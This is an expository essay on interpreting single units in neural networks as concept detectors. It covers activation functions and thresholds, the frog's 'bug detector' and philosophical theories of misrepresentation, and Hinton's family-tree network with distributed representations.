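# Can a Neural Unit's Firing Be Read as Detecting a Concept?

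## What a unit computes and what "firing" means

An artificial neural network is a program built from many small computing elements called units or neurons. A unit takes in a list of numbers and outputs a single number, its activation. Nobody decides in advance what a given unit should respond to. Training adjusts the network until its final answers are good, and the units between input and output end up responding to whatever helps produce those answers. To learn how a trained network works, people often study these units one at a time. They run thousands of images or texts through the network, look at which ones give a unit its highest activations, and name the unit after what those inputs share, such as "dog" or "skyscraper". It is then easy to assume that the "dog" unit's next high activation means the network has detected a dog.

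Reading a unit's firing as detecting a concept is sometimes fair and sometimes badly wrong. To tell which, we need a little arithmetic and careful use of the words "fire" and "detect".

### From inputs to an activation

Each unit has one weight for every number it takes in, plus one extra number, the bias. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

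Suppose a unit has the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the bias −1. For the input (1, 0.5, 0), the sum is 2 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = 0.5. For (0.4, 0, 0), it is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. Because the bias is −1, the weighted inputs must add up to more than 1 for the sum to be positive.

The sum then goes through an activation function, a fixed curve that turns z into the activation. The curve has to bend somewhere. With a straight line, a stack of layers could do no more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a smoother curve that many language models now use, GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. With the first input, ReLU gives 0.5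 and GELU gives 0.5 × 0.69, about 0.35. With the second, ReLU gives 0 and GELU gives −0.2 × 0.42, about −0.08, so a GELU unit can still affect the next layer when its sum is negative.

Units come in layers. All the units of a layer take the same inputs and differ in their weights, so for any one input the layer produces a list of activations, a vector. The music classifier that Das and Hitzler (2026), in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*, trained takes 57 measurements of a three-second clip, passes them through layers of 256, 128 and 32 units, and so has 32 numbers for each clip just before it picks a genre. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the units sit in the feed-forward part of each layer. One set of weights computes the sums, the activation function bends them, and a second set of weights mixes the activations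 into the vector that later layers take in. (Many newer models use gated units, which multiply two readings of the input together.)

One can also treat a weighted combination of a layer's activations as a single quantity, which researchers call a direction. If three units have the activations (0.35, 1.2, 0), the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has the value 0.21 + 0.96 = 1.17. The direction (1, 0, 0) has the value 0.35, which is the first unit's activation, so a single unit is a direction with only one non-zero weight. A unit in the next layer starts by computing such a combination, so it can use a concept spread over many units (a distributed representation) as easily as one that has its own unit. Only the activation function, which acts on each unit separately, makes single units different from other directions. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) use "unit" to mean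 any single number that a network computes from its input, including the value of a direction.

### Spikes, rates and continuous outputs

The word "fire" comes from nerve cells, which send brief electrical impulses, or spikes, along their fibres. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, modelled this mathematically. Their model neuron fires if enough excitatory inputs arrive at about the same moment and no inhibitory one does; otherwise it does not fire. The impulse does not vary in strength, and this "all-or-none" character let them treat each firing as a proposition, true or false. One of the two had long thought of a neuron's response as equivalent to a proposition that "proposed its adequate stimulus", which is very close to the idea that a firing means "X is here".

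Yet in McCulloch and Pitts's own worked example, the proposition is false. A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for only a moment, and cold if it stays there longer. They drew a small net that behaves this way. Its "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. A brief touch of ice therefore makes the heat neuron fire.

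The model leaves out how often a real cell fires. Each spike is all-or-none, but stronger stimulation usually produces more spikes per second. Physiologists therefore often report a firing rate, a graded quantity with a minimum of zero. Artificial units also moved from all-or-none to graded outputs. The earliest put out 1 above the threshold and 0 below. Hendrycks and Gimpel recount that the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, then replaced this step and allowed a "firing rate" interpretation, until ReLU proved easier to train in deep networks.

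The analogy with firing rates fails for GELU because its output can be negative, and a firing rate can't. The output also doesn't always increase with the sum, z. As z decreases from zero, the output falls to about −0.17 near z = −0.75 and then rises back towards zero, so z = −0.2 and z = −1.63 give almost the same activation.

*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (Rossi, 2026) explains GELU using a random threshold. ReLU lets a sum z through if it clears a fixed threshold at zero. If the threshold is instead drawn at random from the bell curve, the average of what gets through is zΦ(z), which is GELU. GELU dips below zero because negative sums sometimes clear an even lower threshold. Rossi also trained small networks with a related curve whose random threshold stays within a fixed interval, so that sums below the interval are fully blocked and sums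 above it pass unchanged. In one image classifier, about 9% of the sums were fully blocked, 2% passed unchanged, and 89% fell in between, so "on" and "off" described only about one sum in nine. This result comes from one small model that used the related curve, not GELU itself.

Negative outputs are small, but they can affect what a model does. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, using three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B) whose units use a curve much like GELU. In each layer, they picked the 1% of units whose sums were distributed least like a bell curve and set only the negative sums to zero. The models became clearly worse at preferring a grammatical sentence to a closely matched ungrammatical one. Doing the same to a random 1% of units had little effect. They had to treat between 20% and 50% of the least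 unusual units to do equal damage to the models' general ability to predict text, and grammar then stayed largely intact. Looking only at the unusual units' high activations would therefore miss a good part of what those units do.

### Somebody chose the threshold

Because a modern unit's output is continuous, "the unit fired" always means "its activation passed some threshold", and the researcher chooses the threshold. The simplest choice is zero. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses it for sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Other researchers use a percentile. A well-known family of methods for image networks considers only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations, a cut-off that La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) criticize as arbitrarily high in *Towards a fuller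 understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) use the top 5% in their simulations in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*.

Still others set thresholds as a share of the highest recorded activation. Das and Hitzler count a clip as strongly activating at 60% of the maximum or above and weakly activating at 20% or below, and drop everything in between. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) set the upper threshold at 80% in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, and call this value "ad-hoc".

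A percentile threshold fixes in advance how often a unit fires, so even a unit with random weights fires 0.5% of the time. A threshold set as a share of the maximum depends on a single extreme input, so it rises if someone adds an image that activates the unit more strongly. The example unit from earlier has a GELU activation of 0.35 on (1, 0.5, 0), so it fires on that input if the threshold is zero. If its highest activation on some dataset is 3, a threshold at 20% of the maximum is 0.6, and the unit does not fire.

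The effect on real units can be large. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, studied the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a network that sorts pictures of scenes. Unit 43 had the label "central reservation", the strip that divides a highway. With the threshold at zero it fired on 95.5% of the pictures that a web search for central reservations returned. It also fired on most of the pictures that did not show one, until the threshold went up:

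| Threshold (share of the unit's maximum) | Firings on other web pictures | Firings on other pictures in a scene dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 85.0% | 44.9% |
| Above 20% | 58.0% | 34.3% |
| Above 40% | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| Above 60% | 2.9% | 3.8% |

A stricter threshold can lose true cases along with false ones, and it can't gain any. Dalal and colleagues give the share of central reservations only for the threshold at zero, so although the bottom row looks like a sharp detector, we can't tell how many true cases it misses.

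The threshold also affects which label a unit gets. When La Rosa and colleagues lowered it, some categories of label became more common and others rarer. Lower activations are also worth examining, because *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that masking activations in other ranges shifted an image network's predictions about as much as masking the highest ones.

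A higher value need not mean more of the same thing. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) examined single components of the vectors that pass between layers in a Llama model, rather than feed-forward units. Among science and technology news items, component 1525 had middling values for stories about microchips. Stories near the upper edge of its range were closer to business news, and those near the lower edge were closer to sport and world news. The paper shows only three sample texts per range, which is enough to illustrate the point but hardly enough to prove it.

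### Four claims in "this unit detects X"

Even with the threshold settled, "this unit detects dogs" can mean four different things, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the unit's activation correlates with the presence of dogs. Most labelling methods aim to establish this. Yan and colleagues define a unit as a function from inputs to numbers, and a concept as a function from inputs to the probability that the concept is present. They define labelling as choosing from a list the concept most similar to the unit on some set of test inputs. This always produces a label, even if no concept on the list fits well. The similarity can also come from something else that tends to occur with the concept. Yan and colleagues imagine a chest X-ray model with a unit labelled "lung opacity" that really responds to one hospital's markings. If that hospital sees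 sicker patients, the unit's activation will correlate with lung opacity even though the label is wrong.

One may instead mean that the unit responds to dogs and little else. Oikarinen and colleagues give a toy case with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit fires on the first three. It responds to both dogs, but only checking the cat shows that it is a pet unit. Researchers measure this selectivity with precision (the share of firings in which the concept is present) and recall (the share of the concept's appearances on which the unit fires).

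The share of a unit's firings that are false depends partly on how rare the concept is. Dalal and colleagues ignored this in interpreting their "buffet" unit. With the threshold at 20% of its maximum, the unit fired on 12.4% of the pictures without a buffet, and they concluded that a detection would be wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But if 100 pictures in 10,000 show a buffet and the unit fires on all of them, it will also fire on about 1,225 of the others, so more than nine in ten firings will be false. Combining units can reduce false firings. Three units in the same network are associated with skyscrapers, and with the threshold at zero, each fires on between 52% and 70% of pictures without skyscrapers. All three fire together on only 29% of those pictures, but on 95% of pictures with skyscrapers.

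So far this section has not covered what the network does with the unit. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) distinguish methods that match activations to concepts from methods that test a unit's effect on the model's predictions. The basic test is ablation, which means setting the unit's activation to zero or to its average and running the network again to see what changes. The average is often the fairer substitute, since a unit whose activation is normally near 3 may never output 0, and an unfamiliar value can itself disrupt the network. If ablation makes the network's answers about dogs worse but doesn't affect its other answers, then changing the unit changes behaviour that concerns dogs.

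Comparison with other behaviour is essential. Kong and colleagues also gave Llama eight tests of science, reading and common sense. The change that had hurt its grammar raised the error on these tests by about 4 percentage points on average, while changing 40% of the least unusual units raised it by 11. Ablation can mislead whether or not behaviour changes. If nothing changes, other units may carry the same information, and nobody can test every group, since even 64 units form 2⁶⁴ groups. If something changes, the unit may serve several functions. Haider and colleagues found that intervening only on the range of values tied to a concept did up to 25 percentage points less harm to other concepts than silencing the whole component.

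The most demanding claim is that the rest of the network uses the activation as a sign of dogs. Ablation alone cannot settle this, because a unit could matter for answers about dogs even if later layers use it as a sign of fur. Better evidence comes from following the unit's outgoing weights, or from raising its activation when there is no dog and checking whether the network responds as if there were one. Most published explanations are what Oikarinen and colleagues call input-based, meaning that they describe the inputs that activate a unit but not its effects. A unit's effects can differ from what its inputs would suggest. In McCulloch and Pitts's net, for example, a brief touch of ice makes the heat neuron fire, which produces a sensation of heat.

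## The frog's bug detector and what makes something a detector

The best-known early "detector" is in the frog's optic nerve. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana, McCulloch and Pitts recorded from single fibres in this nerve. Some responded so well to small, dark, moving objects that the researchers were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". A passing fly should make such a fibre fire, but so does a small black disc. Philosophers have used the case ever since to ask what the firing signifies.

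### What made the fibres fire

A frog hunts by sight and ignores things that don't move, so it will starve surrounded by motionless food. It will leap at a dangled piece of meat, or at anything else about the size of an insect or worm that moves like one.

Light entering a frog's eye falls on about a million receptor cells. A few layers further on, half a million ganglion cells send fibres along the optic nerve to the brain. Each ganglion cell receives signals from many thousands of receptors, so its firing depends on a whole patch of the image, called its receptive field. Earlier physiologists had explored these fields with small spots of light and sorted the fibres by whether they fired when the spot appeared, when it vanished, or both times. Lettvin and colleagues thought that spots of light might be the wrong thing to show a frog. They looked for whatever made a fibre fire most, then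 varied it to find out which aspect mattered. People who name an artificial unit after its top-activating examples also look for what makes it fire most, but they often don't vary those examples to find out which aspect matters.

The frog lay on a cork platform under a damp cloth, with one eye facing the inside of a grey metal hemisphere. Small magnets held objects to the inner surface, and an experimenter moved the objects with a large magnet on the outside. A fine electrode recorded spikes in either the optic nerve or the tectum, the part of the frog's brain where the nerve fibres end.

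Nearly all the fibres fell into four classes. Contrast detectors fire when a sharp edge enters the receptive field, and keep firing if it stops there. Moving-edge detectors fire only while the edge moves. Dimming detectors fire when the light dims. The fourth class is the "bug perceivers", which the paper calls net convexity detectors. A few other fibres track the overall level of darkness. The four classes end in separate layers of the tectum, and each layer forms a complete map of the retina. When the researchers cut the nerve in a few frogs and let it regrow, the same layers formed again without mixing. This is good evidence that the classes exist in the frog and aren't just a convenient way of sorting recordings, although Lettvin and colleagues found some fibres halfway between contrast and convexity detectors.

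The convexity detectors had the most elaborate requirements:

| In the receptive field | Response |
|---|---|
| A small dark object (3° across or less) passes through | Fires during the passage |
| The object moves in and stops | Keeps firing for a long time |
| The lights then go out for a tenth of a second | Stops, and does not resume |
| The straight edge of a large dark object moves in | None |
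| The corner of the same object moves in | Good |
| A dotted pattern moves as a whole | Little or none |
| One dot moves against the rest of the pattern | As if that dot were moving alone |
| An object lighter than the background | Almost none, unless it casts a slight shadow |

In one test, the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers, taken from a frog's point of view, in front of the eye, and the fibre did not respond. They then used a magnet to move a fly-sized object across the picture, and the fibre responded strongly. When they fixed the object to the picture and moved both together, the fibre again did not respond.

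Lettvin and colleagues concluded that the retina analyses the image into edges, curvature, movement and dimming, rather than sending the brain a copy of the pattern of light. Their evidence for this is strong, but their evidence for going from "small, dark, convex and moving" to "bug" is weaker. They report no comparison between a live insect and a disc of the same size. The frog caught nothing during the recordings, so they did not show that these fibres trigger the leap at prey. The name rests on how well the features the fibres respond to match those of the frog's food. In 1953 the physiologist Horace Barlow had used similar reasoning to conclude that a different class of fibres, those that fire both when a light comes on and when it goes off, were the frog's fly detectors. Lettvin and colleagues identified that class with their moving-edge detectors, so the two laboratories had given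 almost the same name to different fibres.

### Barlow's neuron doctrine

In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons* (1969), Barlow recalled that he had at first believed little of what Lettvin and colleagues reported. He changed his mind so completely that in 1972, in *Single Units and Sensation*, he proposed a "neuron doctrine" for the psychology of perception, made up of five "dogmas" listed in The Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*. One is that to understand how a nervous system works, one should study how individual cells interact, rather than anything larger or smaller. Another is that sensory systems represent a stimulus as completely as they can with as few active cells as possible. A third is that development and experience fit cells to recurring patterns in the world.

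Barlow's boldest claim is that perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level cells, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word stands for. One cell's activity would then carry perceptual meaning by itself, much as a word does in a sentence. Barlow expected several such cells to be active at once, so his claim is weaker than the idea of a "grandmother cell" for each person one knows.

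Barlow also proposed that fast firing in one of these cells corresponds to high certainty that its pattern is present. Lettvin and colleagues instead took a fibre's firing rate to measure how much the stimulus has of the quality that excites the fibre most. The frog's convexity detectors fire more when an object moves in jerks and, up to a point, when its edge curves more sharply. These recordings fit both readings, since the rate could measure curvature and jerkiness or the certainty that a bug is there. Similarly, if an artificial unit's activation rises from 3 to 6, we need evidence beyond the activation values to choose between "more dog" and "more surely a dog".

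### Fly, food or small dark moving thing?

The fibre's response to the disc on the magnet is a false alarm if its firing means "fly", but a correct detection if it means "small dark moving thing". The spikes are the same either way, so recording more of them can't show which meaning is correct.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed that the simplest theory, that a signal means whatever causes it, cannot explain error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates the problem with a woman called Joan who glimpses a small fox and takes it for a cat. We would say that Joan is mistaken, but if her belief is about whatever causes beliefs of that kind, it is about "a cat or a small fox", and it is true. Fodor called this the disjunction problem because every apparent error adds another item to the list of things the belief is about. On this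 theory, the frog's fibre would mean "fly, or pellet, or disc, or anything else that makes it fire", and it could never be wrong.

We can say that a unit represents something only if it could misfire. If no firing could count as a mistake, "the fibre represents flies" would mean only that the fibre fires when it fires. To give the firing a meaning, we have to say which firings would be wrong. The unit need never actually make a mistake, as long as there are circumstances in which firing would be one.

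Fred Dretske began with a strict notion of indication. A signal indicates a condition if the condition holds and, given the signal and normal background circumstances, the probability that it holds is 1. Tree rings indicate a tree's age in roughly this sense. Indication leaves no room for error, because a fibre's firing doesn't indicate a fly if there is no fly. This notion is also too strict for the frog. If a fibre sometimes fires at drifting seeds, its firing doesn't make a fly certain, so it doesn't indicate a fly even when one is there.

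Dretske therefore brought in function, saying that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating. Feser (2010) explains the idea with Dretske's example of a doorbell. When a faulty bell rings by itself, we still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. People gave the bell this function, and natural selection can likewise give a function to part of an animal.

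But it is not always clear what the job is. Some bacteria that oxygen would harm carry tiny magnets, which pull them along the earth's magnetic field, down into mud that contains little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. We could say that the magnets then misrepresent where the safe mud is, or that they correctly indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions fit the evolutionary history, because the magnets helped to find the mud only by following the field. The frog's fibre likewise helped to find flies only by responding to small dark moving things. For a time, Dretske held that a signal has a definite meaning only if the animal can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. By that standard, the fibre's signal has no definite meaning if Lettvin and colleagues were right that its wiring is innate. Dretske later seems to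 have dropped the requirement. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails.

Ruth Millikan starts instead with the system that uses the signal. The frog's visual system produces the signal, and a prey-catching system "consumes" it by darting out the tongue. Millikan asks what had to be present for this response to help frogs survive in the past, and her answer is food. A firing therefore means "frog food here, now", and the disc causes a genuine error. The signal doesn't have to be reliable. A frog that snaps at ten specks and catches one fly may do well enough, so the firing can mean food even if there is none nine times in ten.

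Critics say that this yields too much meaning. The snap also does the frog no good if the fly carries an infection or a crow is nearby, so the signal would have to mean that the fly is uninfected and that no crow is about. Millikan replies that the visual system cannot have the function of signalling differences to which it isn't sensitive. Her reply seems to help her opponents too, because the visual system isn't sensitive to the difference between a fly and a disc of the same size either. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga finds a similar difficulty with neurons that guide a dragonfly to its prey. Millikan can explain why they don't signify the pattern of light on the dragonfly's retina, since that pattern doesn't feed the dragonfly. But being a mosquito, being small and being nutritious all help to explain why catching the prey did the dragonfly good, and Artiga argues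 that Millikan's theory doesn't determine which of these the neurons signify.

Karen Neander looks instead at what the cell is built to respond to. As Collier's *Seeing Past Causes* formulates her theory, a state has the content F if and only if its function is to be caused by F. The firing of the frog's fibre then means something like "small dark moving thing", so firing at the disc is not an error. The fibre could still misfire, for instance if damage or an electric current set it off with nothing in view. Neander has to explain why the firing doesn't mean "such-and-such pattern of light on the retina", since that causes it too. She answers that the pattern carries information about the object but the object carries none about the pattern, and that in such a case the object is the content. She meant her theory only for simple perceptual states of this kind, not for human concepts.

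Philosophers have not agreed on which reading is correct, and for many purposes they don't need to. Millikan's reading explains why frogs have such fibres, but Neander's is much better at predicting when one will fire. The label "bug" wrongly predicts that a pale moth against dark leaves will excite the fibre, and fails to predict that a black disc will. Someone who labels an artificial unit usually wants to predict when it will fire, which is a reason to prefer a label like Neander's.

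### From the frog to artificial units

An artificial unit has a history of training rather than evolution, and training keeps changes that improve the network's answers. Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that this makes the unit's function in one way easier to state than an animal's, because engineers specify the quantity that training should improve. The function is harder to state in a language model, which first learns to predict text and then trains further toward a different goal. People also use the model for tasks that neither stage aimed at. Harding avoids this problem by fixing a task in advance and asking what the model represents for the purposes of that task.

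Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must be active when the network receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions (functional role). In a network that adds numbers, for example, a part would represent addition if it were active during every addition and the network could no longer add without it.

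By this standard, Freiesleben finds the evidence for concepts in single units weak. Much of it comes from comparing the area of an image where a unit is highly active with the area where a person has marked a concept. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. The best examples score about 0.3, and the researchers counted anything above 0.04 as a match. For two areas of equal size, 0.3 means that each overlaps a little under half of the other, and 0.04 means an overlap of less than 8%. Even with this low threshold, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, while in one network as many as 37 units matched "airplane". Removing units lowered the network's accuracy on the classes concerned by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. In other experiments, researchers trained networks in a way that discouraged units from responding selectively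 to one class, and found that this could even improve performance.

Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to the network's ability to recognise airplanes, but that doesn't follow. If the 37 units do similar work, removing one should do little harm, and removing them all should do much more. The figures count against the idea that a concept has a single unit to itself, but they leave open whether a group of units represents it. Freiesleben accepts that networks may well learn human concepts in a more distributed form.

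A unit can meet both conditions for more than one concept. Suppose the frog's convexity detectors do drive its leap at prey. They are active when flies are about, and a frog without them would stop catching flies, so they meet both conditions for "fly". They also meet both for "small dark moving thing". As worded, the coactivation condition doesn't even penalize a unit for firing when the concept is absent, so a unit that was always active would meet it.

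Harding gives three criteria for activations to represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property. Her example of an error is a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might explain the error by saying that the model misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. To check this explanation, we need to know what it would mean for something inside the model to represent "verb", and to do so incorrectly in this case.

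For the first criterion Harding uses mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the activations h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z, in bits, and H(Z | h) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know h. Suppose half the specks passing a frog are flies and half are seeds, and a fibre fires at every fly and at half the seeds. Before we look at the fibre, our uncertainty is 1 bit. The fibre fires for three specks in four, and two-thirds of those are flies, which leaves 0.92 bits. When it doesn't fire, the speck must be a seed, which leaves no uncertainty. The average is 0.75 × 0.92, or 0.69 bits, so the fibre carries 0.31 bits of information about flies. On Dretske's definition, the fibre wouldn't indicate flies at all. Mutual information suits artificial units better because it comes in degrees and allows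 for false alarms.

Whether a unit is a detector also depends on its whole set of activations. Harding stresses that a single activation is informative only relative to some way of decoding it, and that the decoding depends on how activations vary across many inputs. So nobody can tell what one high activation means without knowing how the unit responds to other inputs.

Harding tests for information with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the property from the activations. If the probe succeeds on inputs it hasn't seen, the information is there. To test whether the network uses that information, Harding applies a more selective form of ablation, which removes only what the activations carry about the property. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the activations, so Harding uses successful probes as stand-ins for those layers.

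On Harding's account, an activation misrepresents a property if it leads later layers to treat the input as having that property when it doesn't. For example, the model misrepresents the noun "waltzes" if its later layers process the word as they normally process verbs. This is close to Millikan's idea, because what counts as an error depends partly on the part of the system that uses the signal. Researchers can test the explanation by changing the activation to what it normally is for nouns. If this corrects the model's judgement, the explanation gains support. Harding notes that philosophers will still disagree about some cases. If a network receives inputs unlike any in its training, and a unit responds to them just as it was trained to, followers of Neander's approach would usually say that nothing has been misrepresented. The frog's response to the black disc is the same kind of case.

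Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the third criterion, misrepresentation. Yetman's conditions are that an internal state carries information about a feature, that the system can exploit this information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. Harding includes misrepresentation because it explains failure, as correct representation explains success. Yetman answers that neither explains anything by itself. A traveller who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is accurate only for the highways.

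These examples show that a system can contain an error and still give the right answer, or give a wrong answer for some other reason. But the second map is mistaken about the smaller streets, and we can say so only because it represents them and could have shown them correctly. Yetman's objection is a reason not to use success and failure as the test of what a state represents. It does not solve Fodor's problem, so anyone who says that a unit represents dogs still has to say which of its firings would be mistakes.

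## Hinton's family-tree network and concepts spread over many units

In Barlow's neuron doctrine, a single high-level cell has its own meaning, much as a word does. But a network can also represent a concept by a pattern of activations over many units, none of which stands for that concept. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network small enough to show how this works. It encoded each of 24 people in only six units, and Hinton could see how each unit responded to every person.

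### Twenty-four people in six units

The 24 people belong to two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, so everyone in one tree has a counterpart in the other. Twelve relationships, such as father, wife, aunt and nephew, connect them and yield 104 facts, such as that Colin's aunts are Margaret and Jennifer. The network receives a person and a relationship ("Colin, has-aunt") and has to produce the answer.

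Each person and each relationship has its own input unit. The input doesn't indicate that Colin is English or in the youngest generation. The 24 person units feed a layer of six units, and the 12 relationship units feed a separate layer of six. These two groups of six feed a layer of 12, which feeds another layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each possible answer. Activations lie between 0 and 1.

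Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts with back-propagation, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error at the output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. After 1,500 passes through the facts, the correct outputs were always above 0.8 and all others below 0.2. Hinton then tested the network on the four remaining facts. It got all four right in one run and three right in another that started from different random weights.

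Eight test answers are few, but the network could not have got them right just by remembering which people had occurred together. In training, the person in each test question had never occurred with the right answer and had occurred with wrong ones. The network generalised less well when many more facts were missing. Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, later reported a method that generalised better on family relationships than any published before.

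Only one person unit is on at a time, so the weights from the 24 person units show how each of the next six units responds to each person. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded the branch of the family. Hinton had not given the network any of these categories. Most of the other units responded similarly regardless of nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had similar patterns, and the network could apply what it learned about one family to the other. In all four test cases, the network also slightly activated the answer's counterpart in the wrong family.

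None of the six units encoded sex. Hinton explains that each relationship already determines the sex of the answer, so the sex of the first person adds no information. One of the six relationship units did encode the sex of the answer. By the same reasoning, the network could give Christopher and his wife Penelope the same pattern and still answer every question about them correctly, because they have the same children and only one of them has a wife. The network needs to encode only what the task requires, which may not be enough to identify the person.

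So no unit stands for a person, but unit 1 can fairly be read as a detector of nationality. Unit 2 is harder to label, because it fires for two generations if the threshold is low and for only one if it is high. Hinton preferred to describe a unit as dividing the people into two sets, rather than as "meaning" something like "old", and he considered a unit good if its division helped express the regularities in the facts. For example, a later unit could fire when the first person is old and the relationship requires both people to be the same age, and so favour old people as answers. This is a plausible account of how the network uses a property, but Hinton did not remove unit 1 to check whether the network then confused the two families.

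Hinton also made the network's weights easier to interpret by shrinking every weight by 0.2% after each update, so that only useful weights stayed large. This "weight decay" amounts to penalising the sum of the squared weights, so it can also favour spreading one property over two units. A single weight of 1 adds 1 to that sum, while two weights of 0.5 add 0.25 each, or 0.5 in all.

### Local and distributed representation

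*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) defines a local representation as one in which each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (Feldman, 1986) describes one neuron per concept and fully distributed coding as two extremes. Hinton's network uses local representations of people at its input and output and distributed ones in between.

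Whether a representation is distributed also depends on the concept. The six units represent Colin in a distributed way, but unit 1 is close to a local representation of nationality. Someone who looked for a "Colin" unit among the six would find none, and might wrongly conclude that no single unit represents a concept.

Smolensky (1988) made the philosophical case for looking at patterns in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. He hypothesized that the concepts people consciously use to describe a task correspond to complex patterns over many units, and that each unit takes part in many of these patterns. He rejected the idea that a single unit has the kind of meaning a word has. Units perform only simple operations. If their meanings were equally simple, and the weights just recorded how strongly one word suggests another, a network might model how quickly people name words, but it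 could not answer questions or judge grammar.

Smolensky's example is a network that converts English verbs to the past tense. It represents "go" as a large pattern over features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", which describe sequences of speech sounds. Few people would mention that feature when explaining what "go" is, but a phonetician can name it, so a unit that responds to it may still be a concept detector in the sense used here.

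Hinton's network only partly fits Smolensky's hypothesis. It represents each person as a pattern, as Smolensky would expect, but nationality and generation, which are ordinary concepts for describing a family, have their own units. Smolensky stated his hypothesis without defending it, and thought substantial evidence was probably at least a decade away. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor, who named the disjunction problem, and Zenon Pylyshyn objected that psychologists already analysed many things into finer features. They held that the existence of such features does not settle whether the mind works like a network or like a conventional program.

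So people who favour local representation can disagree with people who favour distributed representation about whether single units carry any concept that a person could name. They can also disagree about which concepts single units carry, for instance whole people or just properties of people.

### What a network gains from patterns

One advantage of spreading concepts over many units is capacity. Six units that are either on or off have 2⁶ = 64 possible patterns, more than enough for 24 people. If all 24 are equally likely, a unit reserved for one person is on a twenty-fourth of the time and carries about 0.25 bits of information, while a unit that divides them into two equal groups carries one bit. Reserving units is even less practical for combinations of properties. In his *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton asks whether we have a neuron for a big, yellow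 Volkswagen and, if so, whether it was set aside in advance.

Coarse coding applies the same idea to quantities such as position. A network that records where a dot is on a board of 30 by 30 squares needs 900 units if each square has its own unit. It needs fewer if each unit responds to a dot anywhere in a block of three by three squares, and three sets of these blocks cover the board. The first set starts in the corner, the second is shifted diagonally by one square, and the third by two. A dot activates one unit from each set. Each unit narrows the position down only to nine squares, but the three blocks have exactly one square in common. The sets need 100, 121 and 121 units, because the shifted blocks overhang the edges, so the network can identify any of the 900 squares with 342 units.

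Hinton and colleagues give a general rule for units whose receptive fields have radius r and are scattered at random:

a ∝ n rᵏ⁻¹

Here n is the number of units, k is the number of dimensions, and a is the accuracy, meaning how many different patterns the units produce as the dot moves a standard distance. The pattern changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a field, and a moving dot crosses more edges if the fields are larger. With six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate, even though each unit becomes less specific.

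This works only if the dots are few and well spread out. In the example, dots in squares (1, 1) and (3, 3) already activate every unit that a dot in (2, 2) would activate, so adding the third dot changes nothing. As a rule of thumb, the fields should be about as wide as the spacing between things present at the same time.

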